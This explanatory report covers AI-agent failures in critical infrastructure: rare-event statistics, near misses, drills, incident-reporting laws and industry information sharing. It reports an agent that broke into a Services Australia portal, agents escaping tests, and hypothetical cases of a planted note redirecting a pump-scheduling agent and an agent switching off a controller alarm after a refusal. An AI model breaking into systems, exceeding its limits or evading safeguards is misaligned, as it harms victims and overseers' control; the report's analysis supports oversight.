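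The false result comes partly from the way the totals grow. The total of successes rises until a failure occurs. The total of failures then rises by one, and a new run of successes usually begins. In the statistical analysis, successes therefore appear to lead to failure and failures to success, even when every outcome has the same small chance of being a failure, whatever came before.

Bennett and Snyder proposed looking only at a fixed number of recent attempts and applied this to 111,719 US liver transplants. They found no direct evidence of learning. If a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same centre was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day too, on a base of about 1%, though the uncertainty was wide. That could reflect a temporary problem at the centre. The test looked back ten operations at most, and transplants were about nine days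 apart on average, so it would miss a lesson that took a year to put into practice.

The criticism applies most directly to the launch study, which used both running totals. It applies less to the airline study, which used a three-year window and whose main finding concerns the variety of causes. But airlines with more events also tend to have more varied causes, and the two effects are hard to separate. Bennett and Snyder list both studies among those that use similar methods and say that their own results do not necessarily refute them. The awards committee of Strategy Science (2026), the journal that published the criticism, went further when it gave the paper its annual prize. It argued that fieldwork is more informative than large samples on this question unless researchers fix the method. The fieldwork is less encouraging about whether organisations learn. Tucker and Edmondson, for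 instance, studied hospital nursing and concluded that the hospitals were not learning from their daily problems and errors.

### From airlines to agents

The arithmetic applies to agents as it does to aircraft, as long as its assumptions hold. The finding that small organisations see very few failures also applies to agents, because it follows from the organisations' size. The idea that an operator becomes safer after an agent fails is conjecture.

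One reason for caution is that an independent body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates airline accidents and publishes their causes. Schulze, Barlow and Angus note in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. Agent failures may be rare, but their causes are often unclear, as the dispute over Amazon's Kiro showed, so an operator may misidentify the cause and change the wrong thing.

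Agents also differ from the people in these studies in how they retain lessons. A pilot remembers a fright, but an agent behaves differently next time only if its memory, instructions, permissions or model has changed, and a developer's update may undo the effect of that change. The operator therefore has to build the lesson into its own checks and procedures, so that staff can retest the agent after each update.

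The airline study suggests that pooling reports may not help all operators equally. Haunschild and Sullivan divided airlines into specialists, which flew few types of aircraft, and generalists, which flew many. Specialists improved after varied failures of their own, but their accident rates did not fall as the whole industry gained experience. Generalists showed the reverse pattern. The researchers suggest that generalists may have better access to industry information, departments to analyse it, or more pressure from regulators. If the same pattern holds for operators of AI agents, small utilities, which have the most to gain from other operators' failures, may be the least able to learn from them. However, the study measured industry experience by total miles flown, which also reflects better aircraft and stricter rules, so the result is only indirect evidence about shared reports.

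### Near misses

An operator could count near misses instead of serious failures, because near misses are more common. If agents produced 20 near misses for every serious failure, the operator with 10 agents would see about one near miss a year. But it couldn't turn that count into a failure rate without knowing the ratio, and estimating the ratio requires data on serious failures. A falling count is also ambiguous, because the agents may have improved or staff may have stopped reporting.

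People may draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even though the calculated risk has not changed. In one of their experiments, two groups received the same data on failures, but only one also received a paragraph about a near miss, so any difference between the groups' decisions would come from that paragraph.

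How people interpret a near miss can affect how they respond to the next danger. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested hypothetical decisions about a household in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig facing a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened could prompt precautions. Whether utility staff react the same way to near misses involving AI agents is untested.

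Tinsley and colleagues define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. The pump case fits only partly, because the controller refused the second release as engineers had designed it to. That gives the company some reason to trust the controller more, but no reason to trust the agent or the approval more, since both had already failed. A useful record would show, for each safeguard, whether it worked and whether luck played a part. If the company recorded the refusal only as "no impact", a manager could later count that week in the agent's favour.

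Managers influence whether staff notice near misses. Researchers studied anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that the agency recognised near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Blame discourages staff from reporting them. Executives usually told Edmondson, whom Bennett and Snyder quote, that 2% to 5% of their organisations' failures truly deserved blame, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy. A control-room operator who expects a reprimand for an 11-second approval has little reason to mention the next one. Serious accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, have followed warnings that nobody acted on.

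### What exercises and tests can replace

An operator can practise its response without waiting for failures. On a quiet morning, the water company could announce, as a drill, that an attacker controls its pump agent, and time how long staff take to revoke every credential, save the session and find someone to return pump 2 to service at 16:00. Four drills a year would give it 80 rehearsals in 20 years, the average time the operator in the illustration waits for one serious failure. Drills reveal missing phone numbers, forgotten credentials and people who thought someone else had the authority to act, but not how often the agent will fail.

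Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario that would make a good script for an exercise. An attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other software then reuses the false information, which slows the recovery. A team could walk through this in an afternoon and ask at each stage who would notice and what they could still switch off.

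Deliberate testing can measure how an agent behaves once a particular problem arises. The water company could run its agent 1,000 times against the spare controller, each time with a differently worded note that might cause an overlap. If no overlap occurred, the company could use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate for notes of that kind is below 0.3%. Collecting that many cases from ordinary work would take many years.

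An operator can roughly estimate risk by combining tests with ordinary records. Suppose old work orders contain 40 ambiguous notes a year, the agent turns one in 20 into a double booking, and the approver misses half of the double bookings planted as a test. Together, these figures imply one approved double booking a year. If the controller wrongly allowed one in 1,000 of these, the station would lose two pumps at once about once in 1,000 years. The estimate of approved double bookings is useful for planning, but the estimate of pump losses is probably far too optimistic because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A wrong status reading for one pump could mislead the agent, the approver and the controller together.

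Tests also can't show how often problems that nobody has thought of will occur. Airlines simulate many emergencies, but as Haunschild and Sullivan point out, there are too many possible combinations of events to simulate them all. Agents are even harder to test fully because they read free text, which can vary without limit. They may also behave differently when tested.

Test conditions tend to be easier than those in a working plant. According to Thapa and colleagues, AI security research often assumes offline evaluation, controlled environments and models that researchers can inspect. Infrastructure operators have to keep their systems running, depend on models they can't inspect, and may have only a short time to intervene before someone gets hurt. A company can make its drills more realistic by holding one at night, with the usual expert on leave and one log missing. It will still struggle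 to rehearse a bad update that hits 30 utilities at once, because in a drill it doesn't have to compete with the others for the vendor's help.

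## Which agent incidents must be reported, and to whom

Operators can learn from one another's failures only if they report them. Laws in several countries require them to report some events, mostly cyberattacks and large outages, and US agencies have asked AI developers to report other events voluntarily. These rules may not cover an agent's mistake, because no attacker is involved, even if it does as much damage as an attack.

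### Five duties and their deadlines

The broadest US reporting duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The statute requires a covered operator to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The operator must also preserve the relevant data and send updates until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

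None of this is in force yet. Congress left many details to a regulation, and CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) is only the proposed version. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the rule was still there on 11 November and that its final provisions and effective date remain unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

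CISA's proposed rule covers companies in 16 sectors if they are too large to count as small businesses. It also covers some smaller ones that matter to their sector, such as water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds are exempt unless they are "critical access" hospitals, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *CISA Publishes Proposed Rule for Cyber Reporting* explains.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive of 2022 requires operators of essential and important services to report significant incidents, and each member state puts the directive into effect through its own law. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act places a separate reporting duty on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, usually the developer or vendor. In Australia, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 sets reporting deadlines for operators. US electricity companies report disturbances to the Department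 of Energy on Form DOE-417.

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | The operator, to CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment |
| NIS2 | An incident with a significant impact on the operator's services | The operator, to the national cyber response team or regulator | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
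| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Australia's infrastructure law | A cyber security incident that affects a critical asset | The operator, to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | 12 hours from awareness if it significantly affects the asset's availability; otherwise 72 hours |
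| DOE-417 | Listed disturbances, such as the uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes | The electricity company, to the Department of Energy | 1 hour for the most serious; 6 hours for some others, such as 50,000 customers without power for an hour |

Reporting rules differ most in whether an incident must involve an attacker. DOE-417 mostly doesn't require one, so a company whose agent cuts off 300 megawatts of demand has an hour to report it, just as it would after a storm. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, which also covers faults and human error. Australia's law, by contrast, requires "unauthorised" access, modification or impairment, and CIRCIA's definition includes the phrase "without lawful authority".

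Article 73 is the only one of the five that puts the main reporting duty on the company that supplies the AI. An operator that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the authorities. Reports about infrastructure systems are unlikely before December 2027, when the delayed high-risk requirements take effect. An operator can also become the provider. If the water company made a general-purpose agent a safety component of the pumping station, the AI Act would treat the company as the provider of a high-risk system, and the company would have the main reporting duty.

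### What the October practices count as an incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices and introduces two new terms. A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they may define the task or protect human oversight. The operator is whoever runs the agent, which could be a developer testing a new model. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

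The new terms supplement an existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the agent itself causes the problem, and no computer has to be compromised. NIST, NSA and CISA's examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments and an agent manipulating "physical actuators", such as pumps and valves. One event can be both types of incident. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes a control incident for the organisation running it and a cybersecurity incident for the victim.

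That distinction helps explain why the agencies exclude prompt injection. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is still following an instruction in the agencies' sense, even though it came from an adversary. The same applies to a model with a deliberately hidden backdoor. Separating these cases is useful because staff need to find the attacker and the planted text after a prompt injection, whereas after a control incident they need to learn why the agent exceeded its limits without anyone telling it to.

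The agencies write that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room for mixed cases. Suppose a planted note tells the water company's agent to release a pump, and when the release is refused, the agent finds a way to switch off the controller's alarm. Nobody told the agent to switch off the alarm, so that action could count as a control incident even though the event began with an attack.

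The practices are intended mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers". The Vanguard USA reports that CISA described the main concern as pre-deployment agents with reduced safeguards. This focus makes sense after a summer in which several developers' agents escaped their tests. It also shapes the advice, which includes preserving a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training checkpoints. A developer can do this, but a water company normally has neither the weights nor the checkpoints.

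Operators can still use much of the rest of the advice summarised by National Law Review (2026). After an incident, it recommends pausing similar agents, replaying the event against the strengthened controls before restarting, and recording the risk that remains. The last three practices concern reporting. Organisations should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, report to the government where the law requires it, and share information publicly where appropriate. They should also voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and any system it compromised.

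The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar argues that the focus on developers leaves out the victims. None of the outside organisations that the developers' agents reached was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, so he has an interest in pointing out this gap, but the water company would have the same complaint because its agent did everything through an ordinary account.

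NIST may fill some of the gap when it revises its incident response guide. MeriTalk reports that one part of the revision would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. An incident involving a misread note would fall under the second part, which NIST has not committed to producing.

### One pump failure, two classifications

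In the pump case, the controller stopped the agent from taking a second pump out of service. The agent had either misread a contractor's honest note or followed an instruction that someone planted through the contractor's account. The table classifies both versions under each law, assuming that the law covers the company and that the CIRCIA proposal is final. Several of the classifications are judgements that a regulator or court could reject.

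| Definition | The agent misread the note | Someone planted an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA: substantial cyber incident | No. The supply was unaffected, and the agent may have had lawful authority | No. The planted text may be a cyber incident, but its effects were not substantial |
| NIS2: significant incident | Probably not. It fits the directive's definition of a near miss, which operators may report voluntarily | Possibly. Someone corrupted a record in a way that could have caused severe disruption |
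| AI Act: serious incident | No. There was no serious and irreversible disruption | No, for the same reason |
| Australian law: cyber security incident | Probably not. The agent was entitled to submit schedules | Possibly, within 72 hours, if the change was likely to affect the station |
| DOE-417: electricity disturbance | Not applicable to water. At a power company, no, because nobody lost supply | Not applicable to water. At a power company, possibly, as an attempted cyberattack |
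| US agencies: control incident | Probably not, because the controller blocked the release | No. An adversary instructed the agent |
| US agencies: control near miss | Yes. A voluntary report is appropriate | Probably not. The threatened action was an instructed one |
| NIST: cybersecurity incident | Arguably, as a violation of security policy | Yes |

If the agent misread the note, none of the five laws clearly requires a report. If someone planted the instruction, NIS2 or the Australian law might require one, and the US agencies' new terms no longer apply. The controller's log is the same in both cases, so before the company can classify the event, it has to use the agent trace and the maintenance system's records to find out who wrote the note and why.

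CIRCIA's definition of an incident excludes near misses. The general US definition includes events that "actually or imminently" endanger a system, but the U.S. Code removes the imminent ones for CIRCIA. Operators therefore have no duty under CIRCIA to report an event if the last safeguard works, however many earlier ones failed. Under NIS2, an event is significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption. This threshold is lower than CIRCIA's, but the event must first count as an incident.

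If the controller had also failed and the town had lost water pressure for six hours, the company would have to report the incident under NIS2, whether the cause was the planted instruction or the misreading. It might still have nothing to report under Article 73, because the definition requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible, and the water came back. In Australia, the company would have 12 hours to report the incident if the planted instruction had caused it. If the misreading had caused it, the duty to report would depend on whether the agent's action was "unauthorised", and much the same question arises under CIRCIA.

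### When the agent used valid credentials

CISA's proposed definition of a cyber incident covers an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. According to National Law Review, such an incident is substantial if it badly damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, seriously affects safety and resilience, causes major disruption to operations, or involves a major compromise of a third party. Six hours without water pressure would probably meet the second and third criteria. It is harder to decide whether an agent acted without lawful authority when it had its own account and used a tool it was allowed to use.

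A company lawyer could argue that the agent had authority because the company created its account, granted the permission and approved the schedule. If an engineer with the same permissions had made the same mistake, few people would call it a cyber incident. The lawyer might also cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not "exceeded authorized access" under the main federal hacking law when he used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. That law is a criminal statute with different wording, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows that judges may distinguish the right to enter a system from misuse of that right.

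The opposing argument is that permission to use a tool doesn't cover every use of it. The company allowed its agent to schedule repairs, but it never authorised anyone to leave the town with one pump. Valid credentials don't prove that a use was authorised, because a thief with a stolen password has them too.

CIRCIA also excludes incidents that an entity causes in good faith in response to a specific request by the system's owner, as when a company hires a security tester to attack its network. If the owner's permission always amounted to lawful authority, Congress would probably not have needed this exclusion. This suggests that "without lawful authority" can cover some permitted users who cause harm. But the exclusion might also protect a vendor whose agent did a requested job badly, if a regulator accepted that planning the week's maintenance was a "specific request".

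The purpose of the law supports the narrower reading. CISA has to consider how likely malicious actors are to target companies when it decides which ones to cover, and how sophisticated or novel the tactics were when it defines a substantial incident. A misread note involves no tactics. I therefore think a planted instruction with serious effects would be reportable, because the attacker had no authority regardless of which account the agent used, but an honest misreading with the same effects might well not be. The final rule could settle this question.

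An operator may also have to decide whether to report before it knows the cause. The 72 hours start when it "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, a phrase the statute doesn't define, as National Law Review pointed out. On the morning of the outage, staff might suspect a planted note but need a week to rule one out. A cautious company would report within 72 hours and correct the report later. If the event turns out not to be reportable, the company loses little, because voluntary reports to CISA receive the same legal protections as required ones.

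The report itself may be awkward to complete. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) describes the voluntary form that CISA revised in November. Organisations use it to report whether an incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A planted note could be an attempt to trick an agent, which is close to the second category, but an incident in which the agent simply misread something fits none of the four.

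### Services Australia and the late email

The laws that require operators to report incidents assume that operators will be among the first to know about them. In 2026 an Australian government agency learned of a break-in from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out 83 days earlier. The case shows how reporting can be delayed when someone else holds the information, although it did not involve a failure of an operator's own agent.

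OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

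OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. At 2:42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email at 2:12 pm the next day, a Friday, during their daily check of the inbox. They began validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. The agency reported the incident to ASD that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

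A health statistics portal may not be a critical asset under Australia's infrastructure law, and the US and EU laws would not apply to an Australian agency. But we can still use the dates to test how each kind of deadline works.

Under a rule like CIRCIA's, the reporting deadline depends on when the organisation that experienced the incident recognised it. If that was when staff read the email on 11 September, the report would have been due at 2:12 pm on 14 September, and the agency's actual report was about a day late. If it was when they confirmed the flaw on 15 September, the report would have been due on 18 September and was three days early. A 24-hour early warning like NIS2's would have been due on Saturday 12 September if awareness began with the email.

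None of these rules would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, although it knew about it at least 29 days before it sent the email. All except Article 73 put the duty on the victim. Article 73 puts it on the provider and counts from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. It would not have applied here, because the event falls short of the definition of a serious incident and the agent was internal, not a product on the European market. If it had applied, its usual 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before its email. The report would have gone to a regulator, and Article 73 does not require the provider to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered.

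Services Australia received no notice until 83 days after the break-in, and the report to ASD came five days later. A stricter deadline for victims could have shortened only those last five days. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long". The government set up a taskforce to review its own processes for incidents involving AI. A developer needs time to check a finding before alarming a government, but a brief warning in August would have let Services Australia start checking too.

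The October practices, which the agencies published after the event, are voluntary. They recommend that organisations notify the parties their agents have compromised and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. They also recommend a channel for reports from outsiders. Services Australia had one, but its staff read it once a day.

The water company could face the same delay with its own agent if the vendor hosts it. The vendor might discover in a review that the agent had been following planted notes for weeks, while the company saw only normal schedules. The company's legal deadline for reporting would probably run from when it learned of the problem, but the notes would have been causing damage for weeks by then. The company can reduce the delay with a contract that requires the vendor to phone a named contact within a fixed number of hours of suspecting a problem,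 even if the vendor is still investigating.

### Arguments over wider duties

Some people want to extend mandatory reporting to AI developers. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers prepare a "national security case" before they deploy an advanced system, notify a government agency of incidents, and let the agency help change their safety procedures afterwards. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Information Age reports that the Medicare case has strengthened the Australian government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027.

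These proposals would cover incidents like the one at Services Australia, where the developer knew first. They would do less about incidents in which an operator's own agent misreads a note. To cover those, lawmakers would have to drop the requirement that an attacker be involved, include near misses, or both. Requiring reports is attractive because the value of a pool of reports depends on its coverage, and voluntary reports tend to come from organisations that are already careful.

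Companies object first to the cost. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost the public and private sectors more than $2.6 billion by 2033 and produce over 200,000 reports, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). That comes to about $13,000 per report, although the total also covers work not tied to any one report, such as reading the rule and preparing for it. Filing a report in the first 72 hours also takes staff away from more urgent work, such as restoring a water supply.

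Supporters can reply that most companies would rarely have to report. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate of about 316,000 covered organisations. The agency expects around 25,000 reports a year, so the average organisation would file one every 12 or 13 years. CISA estimates that its current voluntary form takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. That seems optimistic for an agent incident, because staff may need days to find out what the agent read, but the law lets operators report what they know first and add to it later.

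The complaint about duplicate reports is more persuasive. A power company hit by a cyberattack might have to report to the Department of Energy, CISA, its state regulator and the body that oversees grid reliability, each with its own form and deadline. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) criticised the proposal for expanding federal duties without harmonising them with existing ones. CIRCIA exempts an operator from reporting to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. But the exemption applies only once CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement to share reports, and it doesn't cover reports to states.

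National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check that until the rule appears. A new duty to report agent incidents would add another form unless lawmakers built it into existing ones, for example by adding a few questions about the agent, its permissions and its model version.

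Wider duties could also make the useful reports harder to find. If each of the 316,000 organisations reported one agent near miss a year, CISA would receive more than 12 times as many reports as it expects now. Its revised form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, to make reports easier to compare. This would help analysts connect incidents at several utilities where attackers planted instructions for agents. It would help much less when agents misread something without an attacker's involvement, because the catalogue has few suitable terms for such errors.

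Lawmakers could reduce noise in incident reporting by setting different rules for serious harm and near misses. An operator would report serious harm within days, whether or not there was an attacker. Once or twice a year, it would also report how many near misses it had and how many agents it runs. Regulators would then have a near-miss rate as well as reports of serious harm. New York's twice-yearly reports on utilities' use of AI could include the near-miss count. The count would still depend on what each company chose to call a near miss, and a company that looked harder for them would appear less safe than other companies.

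Companies worry about legal exposure because a report is a written account of their own failure, drafted before they understand it. Under the U.S. Code, however, CIRCIA reports are exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws, companies can designate them as proprietary information, and the reports themselves can't be used as evidence in court. The law doesn't protect the underlying facts, so someone who sued the water company could still ask for the controller's log and the record of an 11-second approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that a separate federal programme can also protect information companies send voluntarily from disclosure.

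The October practices may also expose companies to legal risk. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary and expressly not legal guidance. They note that the practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential, and advise companies to have counsel direct investigations where appropriate. Having counsel do so protects the company, but it can also keep the most useful findings from other operators.

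If a company fails to report under CIRCIA, CISA can ask it for the information, then issue a subpoena, and then refer the case to the Attorney General for a civil action. But the U.S. Code exempts state, local, tribal and territorial government entities from all of these measures. Local governments own many US water utilities, so those utilities will have a duty to report serious attacks but will face none of these measures if they don't.

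## How operators share incidents and near misses

If the water company's agent misread an honest note, no law clearly requires the company to report the double-booked pumps. Other utilities will hear about them only if the company chooses to tell someone. The obvious place to report them is an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body through which organisations in one sector exchange security information. Water, electricity, finance and health each have one. An ISAC can't fine its members, and it relies on them for much of its information.

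### One report's route through an ISAC

Procedures differ between ISACs, but in the pump case the company's security manager would typically fill in a form on the ISAC's website or phone one of its analysts. He would label the report under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that security teams use to show how widely information may be shared. Red restricts it to the people in the conversation, amber to organisations that need it to protect themselves or their clients, and green to the wider security community. Anyone may see a report marked clear. The manager might choose amber for the details and green for a short summary.

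The company and the analyst both remove information from the report before other members see it. The table shows what a cautious company might agree to.

| In the company's file | What the ISAC's analyst receives | What other members receive |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the company, station and staff | The company's name and one contact | "A water utility" |
| The contractor's note | The wording, without the work order number | The wording |
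| The full agent trace | The entries for the note, the schedule and the refusal | A short account of what happened |
| The agent product and model version | Both, if the vendor's contract allows it | Both, or just "an LLM scheduling agent" |
| Station layout and the controller's program | Nothing | Nothing |
| The fix: software that rejects overlapping repairs | A description | A description and a suggested test |

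The fix may be the most valuable part of the report, because another utility can add an overlap check without knowing anything else about this company's agent. John Denning, the security chief of the finance sector's FS-ISAC, told a conference panel that sharing becomes valuable when members turn trust into action (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Members can do little with a warning that agents can misread notes, but in an afternoon they can give their own agent a note about two pumps and check whether it schedules both at once.

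The company should get help in return. The analyst may ask questions that staff hadn't thought of, or tell them that two other utilities have had similar trouble. Members sometimes lend each other staff. In 2012, hackers attacking large US banks hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared a name with one of their targets, and other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart. A small utility whose agent fails might need similar help from a larger one that uses the same product.

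Leaving out the company's name makes the first report easier but may discourage later ones. Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, recalled that banks in FS-ISAC's early days were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. The ISAC made sharing easier, and members shared more once they could see who else was doing it. This is only one leader's recollection about banks, but it suggests that the water company should let the ISAC name it to other members if its lawyers can accept that.

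Computers can exchange some reports automatically. CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes technical signs of an attack from machine to machine. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives a malicious website and activity by a known attacker as examples. A firewall can block a web address within seconds of receiving it, but it can't stop an agent from misreading an ordinary word such as "together". Operators have to share lessons about how agents misread text as written explanations, which someone at the other end has to find time to read.

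### What the ISACs have done about agents

At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, the panel discussed AI mostly as a tool for the ISACs' own analysts. Health-ISAC was looking into whether AI could speed up its alerts and daily reports. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC was more sceptical. She feared that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody" of shared information, the record of where each piece came from, and that members would then stop trusting it. In the pump case, for example, if an AI summary turned "the agent may have misread a note" into "an attacker planted a note", members would search for an intruder instead of checking their schedules.

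Anderson also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which she said was considering a cross-sector working group on AI. Its members would exchange best practices for using AI responsibly, which could include how to limit an agent. The group was still only an idea in March, and it is not a system for collecting reports of agent failures. Lindemoen expects infrastructure companies to work together to find safe ways of using AI, as they did with cloud computing.

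President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across all infrastructure sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. In the most recent official account, from February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that agencies were circulating a draft memo and that he had no timeline. He wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to handle things like autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. On that description, it would deal mainly with attacks and might not cover incidents caused by an honest misreading.

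### The government's other channels

In July 2026, while the AI-ISAC was still a draft, the White House opened Gold Eagle, a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered. AI developers, security companies, banks and utilities use it to avoid scanning for the same flaws twice and to decide which to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Reports that meet the requirements become cases in CISA's existing disclosure system, where the finder and the software's maker work on a fix before anyone publishes the flaw.

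This could help the water company if a planted note had exposed a flaw in the agent, because the vendor would have something to repair. It would help less with a misreading, because the model did nothing a programmer would recognise as a bug and the missing overlap check was in the company's own software.

The government has also rebuilt its system of advisory councils for infrastructure. The Trump administration shut down the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in 2025, and CyberScoop notes that more than a year passed before it was replaced. Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), dates from 1 July 2026. ANCHOR-CI brings together sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the summary of the official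 notice in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026). Its initial term is two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

ANCHOR-CI's councils are a place to discuss patterns of failures, not to report individual failures as they happen. Andersen said in February that the new framework would let CISA convene working groups on single topics, such as the security of operational technology. One such group could cover AI agents in plants, but it would need incident reports from the ISACs or the operators themselves.

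In October 2026 Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations and AI companies. The announcement left out CISA, the agency most operators already know (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, experts warned that without CISA the task force could stumble in its work with operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The practical problem for a water company with one security manager is knowing whom to phone.

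### A sharing law on short extensions

Before the manager sends anything, the company's lawyers may ask whether somebody could use it against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which news reports often call "CISA 2015" (not to be confused with the agency CISA), removes several of these concerns. It protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, exempts this sharing from antitrust law, and shields the information from federal and state disclosure requests. Companies must remove personal information first. The law also protects attorney-client privilege (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), which matters to a company whose lawyers directed the investigation.

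The law covers information that helps to identify or defend against cyber threats. A planted instruction fits well. An agent's accidental misreading is less clearly a "threat", so the company could lose the protection in that case, which no reporting law covers either. The Congressional Research Service points out that the act doesn't specifically address AI and that its definitions don't explicitly capture OT, although its definition of an information system does name industrial control systems.

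The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on 20 November 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason why companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) summarises the report and traces what has happened to the law since its original ten years ran out:

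- From 1 October to 12 November 2025 it was not in force.
- It lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, when Congress extended it to 30 September.
- A stopgap funding bill in September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

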